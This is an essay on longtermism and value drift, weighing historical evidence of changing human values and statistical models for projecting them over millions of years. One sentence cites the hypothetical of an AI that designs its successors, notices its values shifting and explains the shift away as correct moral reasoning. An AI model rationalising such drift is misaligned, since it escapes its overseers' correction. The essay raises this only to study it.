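# Will human preferences change radically over millions of years, and should present values guide the future?

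## What is the dispute about, and what counts as a change of preference?

Human preferences are dispositions to rank one outcome above another. They differ from person to person and from century to century. How much they will keep changing matters for longtermism, the moral outlook that gives great weight to humanity's possible future over thousands or millions of years. Longtermists usually judge possible futures by standards that people hold now. If nobody will hold those standards in ten thousand years, longtermists need some reason to apply them to the million years after that. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) says that the range of values people might one day hold is vast, and adopts the philosopher John Danaher's term for the study of it, "axiological futurism".

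Two arguments support opposite conclusions. The argument from fragility says that present values should guide the future, because the future could be enormous and most of the values that might come to control it would create little of worth. *Value is Fragile*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), contains a well-known statement of the claim that most values would create little of worth. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky is happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods that nobody alive could imagine, but he thinks that even that future would have to inherit its standards from human ones.

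The argument from change is that values have changed a great deal through history and nothing obvious stops them from changing further, so effort spent preserving present values is misplaced. In *On Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) compares this history to a random walk, a path of random steps that tends to end up farther from its start over time. He sees no clear limit to how far values can drift.

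"Misplaced" covers several complaints, and evidence against one may not answer the others. One is that preservation is futile because nobody has the power to do it. Hanson roughly holds this view for now, though he allows that people may someday coordinate well enough to manage it. Another is that success would not last. Matthew Barnett, in the discussion under *Saying the quiet part out loud*, argues that without value lock-in (a state in which one set of values controls the future for so long that it is effectively permanent), even AI systems that share human values would only delay the arrival of alien ones. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) similarly argues that those who want to slow AI down would have to show a lasting improvement in humanity's course, not just a delay.

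The remaining complaint is that preserving present values is unjustified. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases recorded conversations in which Hanson makes this complaint to the AI researcher Katja Grace. In the paraphrase, Hanson says that present people choose what to become, and that it seems unfair to deny their descendants the same choice. A reliable way to make values permanent would answer the complaints about futility and brevity but strengthen this one.

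A person can accept the factual premises of both arguments. If values will change without limit, and most of what they could become is worthless, then the outlook is bad, but that doesn't settle whether to resist or give up. Hanson (2025) bases an objection on this overlap in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will come to want things of no human worth. He replies that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones. Whether he is right depends on what kind of change is meant.

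### The timescale

According to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, our species is about 300,000 years old, and a typical species lasts roughly a million years. Writing is about five thousand years old, so the written record of what people wanted covers half of one per cent of a typical species' lifespan. Humanity could also last much longer than a million years. Horseshoe crabs have survived unaltered for hundreds of millions of years, the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more, and descendants who reached younger stars might last a thousand times longer than that.

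Ord treats the value of the future as its average value per year multiplied by the number of years. An improvement in humanity's values that lasted a million years would then be worth a thousand times as much as an equal improvement that faded after a thousand years. This is why the objection that such improvements would not last matters so much to longtermists. If it is right, an improvement would still be worth having, but longtermists would lose most of their reason for ranking it above everything else.

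### Beliefs, options and values

Here, a value is a lasting preference about what matters, strong enough to guide many choices. A commitment to honesty is a value, but a liking for apricots is only a preference. Terminal values are things people want for their own sake, and instrumental values are things they want only as a means to something else. Value change is any change in what people value, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement.

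Decision theory offers a way to separate the cases. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a set of notes on a talk by Hanson, describes the usual picture: a decision has two components, beliefs and values, and a sensible agent revises the beliefs as evidence comes in while the values stay put as an anchor. In symbols, the agent looks at the available actions and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

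EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome *o* is if it takes action *a*, and U(o) is how highly the agent ranks that outcome. An onlooker sees only the agent's choice, which can change because the agent has revised P, because different actions have become available, or because U has changed. If U covers only what the agent wants for its own sake, a change in U is a change in terminal values, and the other two changes alter instrumental values at most.

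### Four ways to turn against slavery

Suppose a landowner in a slaveholding society supports slavery, and one of his descendants condemns it. People would ordinarily say the family's values had changed. At least four different things could have happened.

The descendant may differ from the landowner only in beliefs. Suppose the landowner cared about suffering and believed, as defenders of slavery often claimed, that enslaved people were better off under a master. His descendant cares about suffering just as much, but has read what enslaved people wrote about their lives and knows that the claim was false. The descendant therefore reaches the opposite verdict on slavery while holding the same terminal value.

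New circumstances could produce the same result. Perhaps the landowner wanted cheap labour, and his descendant wants it too but owns machines. The descendant has no use for slavery, so he finds it easy to call it wrong. One test is to imagine the old conditions returning. If support for slavery would return with them, the terminal values never changed. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses similar reasoning to argue that ancient and modern people differ less than they appear to. He says that much ancient worship was transactional, and that a worshipper of Apollo who no longer saw a practical reason for it would be fine with giving it up. Hanson answers that many attitudes to marriage, family, nation, war and death were not means to an end for the people who held them. Both are probably right about some cases.

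Endorsed change does involve a new terminal value. Suppose the landowner cared, for its own sake, about the freedom of his own people and nobody else's, while his descendant cares about everyone's. The landowner's reflected values are those he would hold after learning and thinking much more, under conditions he accepts. If they would lead him to accept the wider concern, the change is endorsed. Mowshowitz thinks most people from the past would come to oppose slavery in this way. Nobody can test this, so it is a guess, though perhaps a good one.

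Value drift is change that the earlier holders would not endorse even after informed reflection. Suppose the landowner is an aristocrat who sees mastery over other people as part of a good life, and no fact or amount of reflection would change his mind. From his standpoint, abolition is value drift. Nearly everyone today would also call it a great improvement, which is consistent because calling a change value drift leaves open whose values are right. In the worry about the future, present people take the landowner's place. If a society slid back into slavery over ten generations, each a little more used to it than the last, that would be value drift from the standpoint of people who now reject slavery on reflection, however content the society's members were.

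The definition relies on the judgment of the earlier holders, which matters because later holders tend to approve of whatever values they have ended up with. *Value drift threat models*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, raises the possibility that such a system might notice its values shifting and attribute the shift to correct moral reasoning, as society does with its own change of mind about slavery. Society may well be right, but its later approval is weak evidence, since a society that had come to hold terrible values would probably approve of them too.

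Yudkowsky adds that changing for the better requires some criterion of better, and people can only start from the criteria they already have. An unsigned comment under Hanson's 2025 post applies this point to his objection with a comparison to engines. A knowledgeable engineer can alter a blueprint and still have a working engine, whereas random alterations will ruin it. On this reading, the argument from fragility counts only against change that no present standard guides, not against all changed descendants. Hanson could still reply that very little past change was guided by anyone, and in the conversation with Mowshowitz he does say that arguments are a weak source of value change compared with people going along with their world.

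In any real population all four things happen at once, often to the same person. A poll could show the same fall in support for slavery whichever of them caused it. A change caused by new beliefs would reverse if the evidence did, and one caused by new circumstances would fade if those circumstances went away, while a new terminal value could survive both. Telling endorsed change from value drift is even harder, because it depends on what people would have accepted if they had considered it, which they never did.

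Introspection is of limited help in identifying terminal values. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says people do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agrees, but adds that a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would clearly lack whatever she cares about. Her reply seems fair, because someone can be unsure what their terminal values are and still be quite sure that a particular future does not satisfy them.

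### Two uses of the word "drift"

Many writers use "value drift" for any kind of value change. Barnett defines it as change in cultural, social, personal, biological and political values over time. Hanson uses the term more broadly still. He counts a shift in the values that shape the world even if no individual's values change, as when people with one set of values gain power or numbers at the expense of people with another. Others include disapproval in the definition. A commenter under Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* describes value drift as a failure to preserve values, and one that earlier humans do not endorse.

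Here "value change" is the broad term, which includes Hanson's shifts of power and numbers, and "value drift" means only change for the worse by present standards. If one term covered both, readers could easily mistake the plentiful evidence that values change for evidence that they change for the worse. Someone who has noticed that abolition was a change may also conclude, from the same confusion, that drift is nothing to worry about.

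### The ladder of abstraction

Even after sorting the causes, two people can disagree about whether the same history shows a change in values, because they describe the values at different levels of generality. Hanson gives an example in the conversation with Grace that Lantz paraphrases. Someone who likes a particular song might not mind it disappearing so long as people still like hip hop. They might not mind hip hop disappearing so long as people still like music. They might even let music go, if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that left room for skill and expression. Hanson asks where a person should stop generalizing, and says it bothers him that no principle settles it.

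Whether musical values have changed since 1500 depends on how generally we describe them. Hardly anyone today loves the songs that a listener in 1500 loved, and the genres are mostly different too. But listeners in both periods like music, so at that more general level nothing has changed.

Slavery is a similar case. The view that one person may own another has gone from wide acceptance to wide condemnation. Yet people in both periods might have agreed that they should treat members of their community decently, even though their ideas of who counted as a member differed greatly. The Foresight Institute notes make a similar contrast between hunger, sleep and the need for shelter, which look constant, and laws and mission statements, which plainly do not.

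Grace answers Hanson that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. For example, she enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy other foods instead, but she does not want to lose the value of having food she likes. So she can say which rung she cares about in her own case. Hanson replies that this gets harder for remote choices. He says an observer can infer people's values fairly precisely from what they do, but only for options close to those they have actually faced, and nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and a galaxy with something similar. I think most people would accept Grace's principle, but it gives little guidance to someone who cannot tell which rung they care about.

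A value's place on the ladder does not determine whether it is terminal or instrumental. A parent loves a particular child for that child's own sake and would not accept another child as a replacement. So terminal values can be low on the ladder, and a value that disappears from there was not necessarily just a means to something else.

Values can also be described too abstractly. "People enjoy whatever they enjoy" will be true in any future that has people in it, and a version of it is true even of the mind Yudkowsky imagines, which repeats one experience endlessly. A value described that loosely cannot change, so its survival should not reassure us.

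Some of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky arises because they discuss values at different levels of generality. When Grace asks whether human values have really changed that much, Hanson points to gender, family, work, religion and fashion, which are mostly at a middle level. Yudkowsky's list of what a worthwhile future needs is more general: sentient beings with enjoyable and varied experiences, who learn, discover and choose freely. Family and religion could change beyond recognition without affecting anything on that list. However, Hanson does not concede that the more general values are safe from change. When Grace suggests that happiness is a core value that has lasted through all the change, he answers that ancient people did not care much about happiness, compared with people now.

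## How much have human preferences changed so far?

Hanson's remark about happiness is a claim about history, as is much of what he and his critics say about the future. In the conversation with Mowshowitz that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson lists what would upset a visitor from the ancient world. People no longer worship the visitor's gods, honour their family lineages or treat their elders with respect, and they talk back to authority. They are more self-indulgent and promiscuous, and they care more about romance and less about devotion to family. Many visitors would also dislike how people now command and destroy nature.

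These are all things a past person would mind, which makes them better evidence than a list of differences. Hanson also tries to separate changes in attitude from gains in power, such as longer lives and better houses. The item about nature is hard to classify, because an ancient farmer who cleared all the forest he could with an axe might have cleared far more with a bulldozer.

Several items on the list may also be parts of the same change. A general loss of deference would account for the changes in how people regard gods, lineage, elders and authority, which make up half the list. The changes in romance and promiscuity may have followed once families lost control over whom their children married. This would still be a big change, but it would be weaker evidence that everything people value is changing.

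### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Hanson explains such changes by competition between cultures. The practices of successful cultures spread because those cultures last, grow and attract imitators. Different practices succeed when conditions change, so farming favoured different values from foraging. Over the past few centuries, wealth has relaxed the pressures that made people adopt farmer values, and people have partly returned to forager values. Hanson thinks they now live by both, with hierarchy and obedience at work, and travel, art, democracy and promiscuity outside work.

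This partial return fits poorly with Hanson's other picture of value change, the random walk, which has no tendency to head back towards its starting point. If people drop farmer values as soon as they are rich enough to, then thousands of years of farming may have suppressed some older dispositions without replacing them. Hanson could answer that conditions shape values and that conditions can change in any direction. But then changing conditions would explain much more of the past change in values than random drift would.

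In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris says that most people today think democracy and gender equality are good and violence and inequality of wealth are bad. He says most people who lived in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. If he is right, the majority view on these four central questions reversed only in the last two centuries or so.

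Morris proposes that the cause is how societies capture energy, whether from wild plants and animals, from crops and livestock, or from coal, oil and gas. He argues that each source strictly limits the kinds of society that can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards particular values. Fossil fuels favour open, democratic societies, so people in a fossil-fuel world come to value openness and democracy. Danaher cites this theory in *Axiological Futurism* when he discusses slavery. He thinks it is probably no accident that states abolished slavery after the industrial revolution was under way, since machines reduced the need for slave labour, which had become important with the shift to agriculture.

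One *Book Review* calls Morris's approach "controversially materialist". His theory also draws broad conclusions from few cases, covering twenty thousand years but only two great transitions. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, so historians can check whether similar values appeared each time. The move to fossil fuels is a much poorer test because it began in one corner of Europe and spread along with European trade, conquest and schooling. If a country began to burn coal and then gave women the vote, the cause may have been the new energy source or European influence.

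Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that the values it explains were instrumental. A value can be useful to a society without being a means to anything for the person who holds it. Suppose farming estates stay together better when daughters obey their fathers, and families who believe in obedience therefore prosper and multiply. A father in such a family needn't know this, and may think obedience is sacred and worth losing an estate for. Morris's mechanism could work entirely through terminal values of this kind.

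Mowshowitz seems to overlook the difference when he answers Hanson's list. He says that most of the old attitudes were necessary for prosperity and social order, as if that made their loss less serious. Hanson agrees that some were adaptive, and asks whether Mowshowitz wants to keep the adaptive features or the ones he likes. This is a good question because a person who loved his lineage for its own sake would not be comforted to hear that the economy no longer depends on it.

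Morris printed several replies in the same book, among them the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's "Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self". Morris's theory is about what people have valued, so it leaves open whether any values are eternal. Somebody who thinks that slavery was always wrong can accept the theory and add that most farmers were mistaken. Danaher similarly notes that even a believer in timeless moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of those truths, and their attitudes to them, have changed.

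If energy sources determine which values spread, though, a believer in timeless truths has to explain why people came closer to the truth just when they started burning coal. Coal may have helped by making people richer, which gave them more schooling and more safety in which to think. At least some of the change would then be endorsed change. But this explanation, in which coal did more than favor whatever values kept factories running, is a weaker theory than the one Morris proposes.

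### What may have stayed the same

Grace thinks instrumental values have changed a lot while core values have changed little. She suggests that biology may keep the core values stable, since humans are a particular kind of creature and couldn't come to value just anything. Hanson replies that humans are highly plastic and calls this the main lesson of anthropology. He says in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.

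The anthropological evidence counts against a narrow core of shared preferences, but it can't rule out a broad one. Every culture on record might have valued the respect of neighbours, even if one respected warriors and another monks. Whether that counts as variety or constancy depends on how abstractly we describe preferences. If there is no principled way to choose the level of abstraction, Hanson's choice of a middle level is no better justified than Grace's choice of the most abstract one.

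Happiness, the value Grace names, is a hard case for her. Hanson's claim that ancient people cared little about it could mean that they rarely made it an explicit aim, or that they were indifferent to whether their lives felt good. The historical record supports the first reading better than the second. People who say that duty comes first may still grieve when a child dies and enjoy a feast. But if they would knowingly have given up most of their enjoyment for the honour of their lineage, and most people now would not, then happiness has persisted as a core value while becoming much more important relative to honour.

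Mowshowitz relies more on how people from the past would judge the present than on what has stayed constant. He thinks the average ancient Greek or Egyptian, brought into the present, would be shocked for a while and then see a lot of good in it, including the houses, better health and longer lives. He expects a more mixed verdict on modern attitudes, but thinks most past people would endorse most of those attitudes on reflection. He makes an exception for some people with strong religious beliefs, who might see the modern world as very bad.

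That exception may be bigger than he allows. Gods and lineages top Hanson's list, and if people in many past societies took them as seriously as Hanson supposes, those who would reject the present world weren't a small minority. Mowshowitz's point about transactional worship might apply to a sacrifice for good weather, but it doesn't obviously apply to a family that tended its ancestors' graves for centuries.

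He also makes the comparison in the other direction. If someone offered him a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, he wouldn't be especially happy with it, because those aren't his values, but he would be mostly fine with it. He says the same of most, but not all, past civilisations. This comparison is arguably more useful for the dispute than counting changes, because two sets of values can differ on a hundred points and still each contain enough of what the other side wants. However, this is only one man's judgement, and he is imagining a whole civilisation from outside. A slave or a younger son's wife living in that civilisation might not find it mostly fine.

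In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses Plato to test how much human preferences have changed. People still read the Socratic dialogues after about 2,500 years, partly because their questions still seem relevant. Aaronson thinks Plato would find the present disorienting at first but might find it ordinary after a decade. Hanson says many people would call this convergence conditional, because Plato would adapt as a human and other kinds of minds might not.

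Plato's approval after ten years could come from better information, or it could come from habit and the wish to get on with his neighbours, which would be weaker than endorsement after informed reflection. Hanson himself says that people may adapt to strange futures and grow to approve of them, and that they mostly go along with their world.

A reverse trip, in which a modern professor spends ten years as a respected citizen of ancient Athens, would help to tell learning from adaptation. If she came home still opposed to slavery, and Plato stayed opposed to it after he went back, that would suggest that the visitors had learned something. If each simply picked up the local view, that would show how adaptable people are, which is Hanson's point. Nobody can run the experiment, but it shows that Mowshowitz and Aaronson need past people to change their minds for reasons that would also keep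 a modern person from changing back.

### Which part of morality changed

Some of this disagreement comes from treating "values" as one quantity that has changed by some amount. Danaher instead divides values into parts, defining an axiology as a view of what is good and bad, which beings count morally, how important each good and each being is, and whether people should promote the goods, protect them or treat them in some other way. He identifies three ways an axiology can change: the list of goods and bads can gain or lose an item, the circle of beings who count can grow or shrink, and the ranking of goods or beings can change.

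Danaher says that the end of slavery and the enfranchisement of women could be read as extending moral concern to more people or as ranking those already included more equally. On either reading, the goods people valued might have stayed exactly the same. A landowner, for example, could already have prized freedom, but only for his own people. So abolition, the change people most often cite as proof that values are unstable, may mainly have changed who gets these goods.

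Other changes do alter the list of goods. As industrial societies have become less religious, many people have stopped thinking of premarital sex and contraception as bad. Chastity and piety were goods that people organised their lives around, and many of their descendants no longer value either. This is harder to fit with Grace's view than abolition is. She could say that chastity was a means to stable families and known paternity, and that contraception changed the options. Some parents surely thought about it that way, but other people would have kept a vow of chastity that had no practical use to anyone.

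The moral circle has also shrunk at times. Danaher gives the examples of fascism and nationalism, which excluded some people or lowered their moral rank. He notes that people usually look back on expansions as progress, but that the trend is not guaranteed to continue. Later approval is weak evidence of progress here too, especially because many of those who approve are descended from people the expansion included.

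Attitudes that seem new were often old minority views. Danaher notes that some people may always have contested the claim that slaves and women were morally inferior, citing a passage in Aristotle's *Politics*. If some Greeks thought slavery unjust, the idea existed more than two thousand years before abolition. In the nineteenth century, more people held it and they had more power. Historians who look only at the dominant views of each age will therefore see larger changes than those who look at the whole range of opinion. This supports Grace to some extent, because it suggests that support has mostly shifted among values people already had. But a change in which values prevail can affect the world as much as the appearance of a new value.

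Present-day societies also differ a good deal in what they value. Danaher reports the philosopher Owen Flanagan's comparison of Western liberal communities, which value the individual self and righteous anger, with Buddhist communities, which usually deny or play down the value of both. These groups have the same biology and, in many cases, use the same technology, so their deep differences count against any theory on which biology or energy alone determines what people value.

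Two psychological theories suggest that human values vary only within limits. Moral foundations theory holds that human moral psychology has five or perhaps six basic dimensions of value. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argue that morality is about cooperation. On their account, humans play seven basic cooperative games, and moral systems differ in how they solve the games and combine the solutions. A society that divides an inheritance equally and one that gives it all to the eldest son would then be solving the same problem in different ways.

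If a theory like Curry's is right, Hanson and Grace are each describing part of the same structure. Solutions to the problems of cooperation vary a great deal, but the problems hardly change, at least while people remain social animals who have to share things, settle disputes and raise children. This is probably the best reading of the historical evidence as a whole, though it leaves out things people value that have nothing to do with cooperation, such as music, solitude or knowledge for its own sake. It also allows the priorities among the seven problems to change, so societies facing the same problems can still differ as much as one with a slave market and one with a welfare state.

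### Did values do the changing?

A related question is how much of the change in human life values explain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that humanity has never really controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common, or that hierarchies and gender divisions would become stricter. Nobody chose the transition to the modern world either, and hardly anyone understood it as it happened.

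A later reply in the thread, apparently also Garfinkel's, applies this to values. The rise of farming wasn't driven by people becoming less egalitarian, more in favour of slavery, more attached to a settled life or more willing to risk disease. Such changes did occur, but they were to a significant degree "downstream of technological/economic change". On this view, people started to farm for other reasons, farming made societies more hierarchical, and people came to see hierarchy as proper.

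Another commenter objected, citing vegetarianism, which for centuries has been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. People's conduct therefore differs greatly even where many of the material conditions are roughly the same. The commenter thinks this difference also matters morally, because factory farming is plausibly one of the larger sources of suffering that humans now cause.

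The reply accepts that such variation is important and sometimes lasts. Europe, for example, has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years. But the reply argues that technological and economic change has mattered more over long enough periods. The average human society of AD 1000 was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and by the reply's rough estimate, the difference would have been less than half as large without those changes.

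The figure is an intuition, as the reply itself admits, and no data lie behind it. It is also about the *average* society, which favours technology more than a reader might notice. Suppose that over some period each society *i* changes by

c_i = T + d_i

where T is a push that technology gives to all of them in the same direction and d_i is that society's own drift. Suppose also that there are 100 societies, that their drifts are independent and equally likely to go either way, and that each is typically as large as T. In any one society drift then matters as much as technology. In the average of all 100, the drifts mostly cancel, and what is left of them is typically about a tenth of T (the typical drift divided by the square root of 100). Real societies copy and conquer their neighbours, so their drifts aren't independent and less of the drift would cancel. Still, the claim about averages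 could be true while vegetarianism, or any other local tradition, shaped a particular society as much as its technology did.

The estimate also measures differences between societies, and values are only one part of a society. A village with iron ploughs, taxes and a priesthood differs from a foraging band in many ways unrelated to what people ultimately want. One commenter in the thread says that, on some more absolute scale, human values 150,000 years ago don't seem all that different from human values now. That is compatible with nearly everything Garfinkel claims, and he also says he wouldn't expect values to drift arbitrarily far without further technological development.

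Garfinkel and Hanson agree more than the framing suggests, since both think that cultural change has roughly followed technological change. But a change in values can be deep even if technology caused it. If farming made people sincerely believe that some are born to rule, then it changed their values. The link between technology and culture matters more for prediction, because forecasting future values would require forecasting future technology.

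Danaher doubts that material changes and ideas can be separated so cleanly as causes of moral change, and he expects a complicated feedback loop between them. People's desires influence which technologies they build, and those technologies then change how people act and what they come to value. He draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that a technology can do this by making new actions possible or by supplying new metaphors and concepts for thinking about the world. As another example, he cites the ethicist Shannon Vallor's claim that communications technology obliges people to widen their moral concern from the local to the global.

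As examples of ideas changing morality, Danaher cites J. B. Schneewind's history of the debates that gave rise to modern liberal morality, with its focus on the autonomous individual, and Kwame Anthony Appiah's study of three moral revolutions in which changing conceptions of honour played a key part. An appeal to honour can change what people do without giving them a reason to think the old practice wrong. A man who gives up duelling because his friends laugh at duellists has changed his conduct, and perhaps in time his values, without reflecting on whether duelling is wrong. Danaher lists this kind of persuasion, along with fear and the example of attractive people, beside the drivers that work through reasoning. Past changes that came about through such persuasion can't be counted as clearly endorsed.

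### What measurement can and cannot add

The historian Jonathan Spence titled his reply to Morris "But What Was It Really Like? The Limitations of Measuring Historical Values", and those limitations are severe. No writing survives from roughly the first half of the ten thousand years that Morris contrasts with the present. For most of the rest, few people could write, and they were usually men of some standing. Laws record what rulers demanded, but if a law had to be repeated every generation, people may have been ignoring it.

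For everyone else, historians have to infer values from how people lived, which risks circular reasoning. If the main evidence that farmers approved of hierarchy is that they lived in hierarchies, those hierarchies can't also be evidence that farming societies rewarded people who approved of them. A peasant who bowed to his lord may have believed in lordship or feared a beating. Revolts and runaway serfs suggest that at least some peasants bowed out of fear, in which case the values of ordinary farmers were closer to modern ones than their conduct was.

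Opinion surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly, and a survey that repeats its questions can track change. But the World Values Survey, a large international project of this kind, began only in 1981, so it covers less than one per cent of recorded history, all of it in the fossil-fuel age. It can show how quickly answers change in an industrial world, but it includes no society moving from foraging to farming.

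Comparisons between living societies are a partial substitute, and Danaher recommends them as natural experiments. Researchers can study how values vary with climate, wealth or ways of making a living. But it is a mistake to treat the differences as stages in time, because a group that forages today has as long a history as people who live in cities, and may have spent much of it trading with farmers or retreating from them. Such comparisons are better evidence of how widely human values can vary than of the order in which they changed.

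None of these methods measures terminal values directly. If fewer parents say in a survey that children should learn obedience, the decline could be due to new beliefs, new circumstances or a new terminal value. The same is true of a shift in answers to a poll about slavery.

Choices in experiments with real money can also reflect people's beliefs and circumstances as well as their preferences. People in one country may give a stranger more of a windfall than people in another because they care more about strangers, because generosity is good for their reputation where they live, or because they believe a god will repay them. A person who waits a year for a larger sum may be patient, or may trust the experimenter to pay.

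Stable answers are as ambiguous as changing ones. A medieval peasant and a modern office worker might both say that family matters more than anything else. The peasant might mean that nobody else will feed him when he is old, while the office worker, who has a pension, might mean that she loves her children. Hanson would count that as a change hidden by the wording. Grace could reply that the peasant probably loved his children too, and that no survey would show how much that love influenced his answer.

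## Can past rates of change be projected over millions of years?

Even a perfect history of human values would cover only a tiny part of the period that longtermists care about. Projecting five thousand years of written records over a million years requires an assumption about how values change, and that assumption can affect the projection more than the records do. Hanson assumes a random walk, while people who expect moral concern to keep widening assume a steady trend. Grace's view that biology keeps core values stable implies that values vary only within limits.

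### Trend, walk and pull-back

Suppose researchers could score one value, such as how much people care about strangers, on a numerical scale. Call the typical shift over a thousand years one unit, and let *t* be the time elapsed in thousands of years. Under a steady trend the score keeps moving in the same direction at the same speed *m*:

change = m × t

If *m* is 1, the score moves 1,000 units in a million years.

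In a random walk each step is independent of earlier ones, so steps in opposite directions partly cancel. The typical distance from the start (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of time, where *s* is the typical shift per thousand years:

typical change = s × √t

If *s* is 1, that comes to about 32 units after a million years.

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which bears the names of two physicists, adds a pull towards a centre, and the pull gets stronger as the score moves away. In each short interval *dt* the score *V* changes by

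dV = −((V − c) / τ) × dt + s × dW

Here *c* is the centre, *dW* is a random shock and τ is the pull-back time. If the shocks stopped, the score would lose about 63 per cent of its distance from the centre in each period of length τ. A score that starts at the centre typically ends up this far away:

typical change = s × √((τ / 2) × (1 − e^(−2t/τ)))

With a pull-back time of 5,000 years, the typical distance levels off at about 1.6 units and stays there.

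| Time elapsed | Steady trend | Random walk | Random walk with pull-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 years | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 years | 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1,000 | 32 | 1.6 |

After one millennium, the typical distance from the starting point is 1 unit under the random walk and 0.91 under the pull-back model. No survey or archive could detect that difference. Even over all of written history, a society that ended up 1.5 units from where it began would easily fit either model. Yet after a million years, the typical distance under the random walk is twenty times that under the pull-back model.

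Measuring more often would help little, because the pull shows up only in records that span several pull-back times. Biologists sometimes have records that long. *Reconstructed evolutionary patterns for crocodile-line archosaurs demonstrate impact of failure to log-transform body size data* reanalyses body size in crocodiles and their extinct relatives, and finds strong support for the pull-back model over a plain random walk. It estimates that a displacement from the centre halves in about 43 million years, and its record covers about 250 million years, or nearly six half-lives. In the example above, the half-life would be about 3,500 years, so written history would cover less than 1.5 half-lives.

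The models also differ in how likely a value is to stay near its starting point. After a million years, a random walk has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of being within one unit of where it started, compared with about 47 per cent with the pull-back. If a good future depends on three independent values each staying that close, the chances fall to about one in 60,000 for the random walk and one in nine with the pull-back. If Yudkowsky is right that losing a single value can ruin a future, people who believe in the random walk should be far more worried than those who believe in the pull-back.

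Even under the pull-back model, values could move far from today's. The model predicts that values will stay near a centre, which may not be where they are now. If modern values are an unusual product of wealth, the model predicts that they will drift back to what is normal for humans. The centre may also move. If it takes a random walk, values will follow it, and over long enough periods the pull-back will make little difference to how far they go.

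### Why longer records show slower change

The models also differ in how the measured rate of change depends on the length of the interval, t. The measured rate is the amount of change divided by t, so a steady trend gives the same rate over any interval. In a random walk, the change grows as √t, so the rate falls as 1/√t. In the pull-back model, the change eventually stops growing, and the rate then falls as 1/t.

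The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed in 1983 that rates of evolution fall as the measurement interval gets longer. *Temporal Scaling and Evolutionary Mode* (Gingerich, 2019) describes how to use the steepness of this fall to tell different kinds of history apart. On a plot of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, a directional series has a slope near 0, a random one near −0.5 and a stationary one near −1.

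Human artefacts show a similar fall. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) collected 573 rates of change in measurements such as the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the size of longhouses, and compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The slope was about −0.6 for artefacts and about −0.8 for animals.

Perreault's figures show that a short-term rate can greatly overstate long-term change. The typical change in an artefact's dimensions was about 2.2 per cent over one year. A pot that grew at that rate for a thousand years would end up billions of times its original size, but the typical change over a thousand years was only about 42 per cent. The long-term figure is so much smaller because potters who make thicker walls in one decade often make thinner ones in the next, and a measurement over a long period captures only the net change.

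A slope of −0.6 means that accumulated change grows roughly as t^0.4. If that held for a million years, one unit of change over the first thousand years would grow to about 16 units, half the random walk's figure and ten times the pull-back model's. No archaeological pottery series is that long, so the figure of 16 only illustrates what the slope would imply.

These plots also have a statistical problem. A rate has time in its denominator, so plotting rates against time nearly always produces a downward slope. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, looked at changes that happened within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish. These changes can't be evolution from one generation to the next, but their rates still fell with time, with a slope that De Lisle and Svensson could not distinguish from −1. They recommend looking directly at how much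 change accumulates. On that test, Perreault's artefacts did accumulate change, because their slope was clearly shallower than −1.

The slope still does not identify the process, because quite different processes can produce the same slope. In De Lisle and Svensson's simulations, for example, a population that closely follows a randomly moving optimum can produce the slope of a pure random walk. Even with a good long-term measurement of human values, then, we might not be able to tell whether they had drifted freely or adapted to conditions that had themselves drifted.

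Whatever its cause, the fall in measured rates over longer intervals distorts comparisons between periods. Historians can measure change since 1950 decade by decade, but an archaeologist studying the Stone Age may have to compare layers thousands of years apart. Given Perreault's slope, change over 50 years would look about sixteen times as fast as change over 5,000 years, even if the underlying process were identical. Perreault concludes that this effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record.

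### Long calm and sudden bursts

All three models assume that the process stays the same throughout, which may be wrong. *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combines about 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, and lizards and snakes, from field studies, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over periods of less than a million years, body size often changed rapidly, but the changes stayed within bounds and did not accumulate. Over longer periods, from one million to 360 million years, differences in body size between species kept increasing. The model that fitted best combined small, bounded fluctuations with rare, large bursts of change.

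Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations are responses to local conditions, while a burst is a permanent move to a different way of life. A blog post about the paper, *Want evolutionary change?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), describes one way this could work. Natural selection may favour large bodies in one population and small ones in another, but interbreeding keeps the species as a whole near the middle. A big change then requires either a lasting pressure on every population, which is rare, or the species' collapse to a single population.

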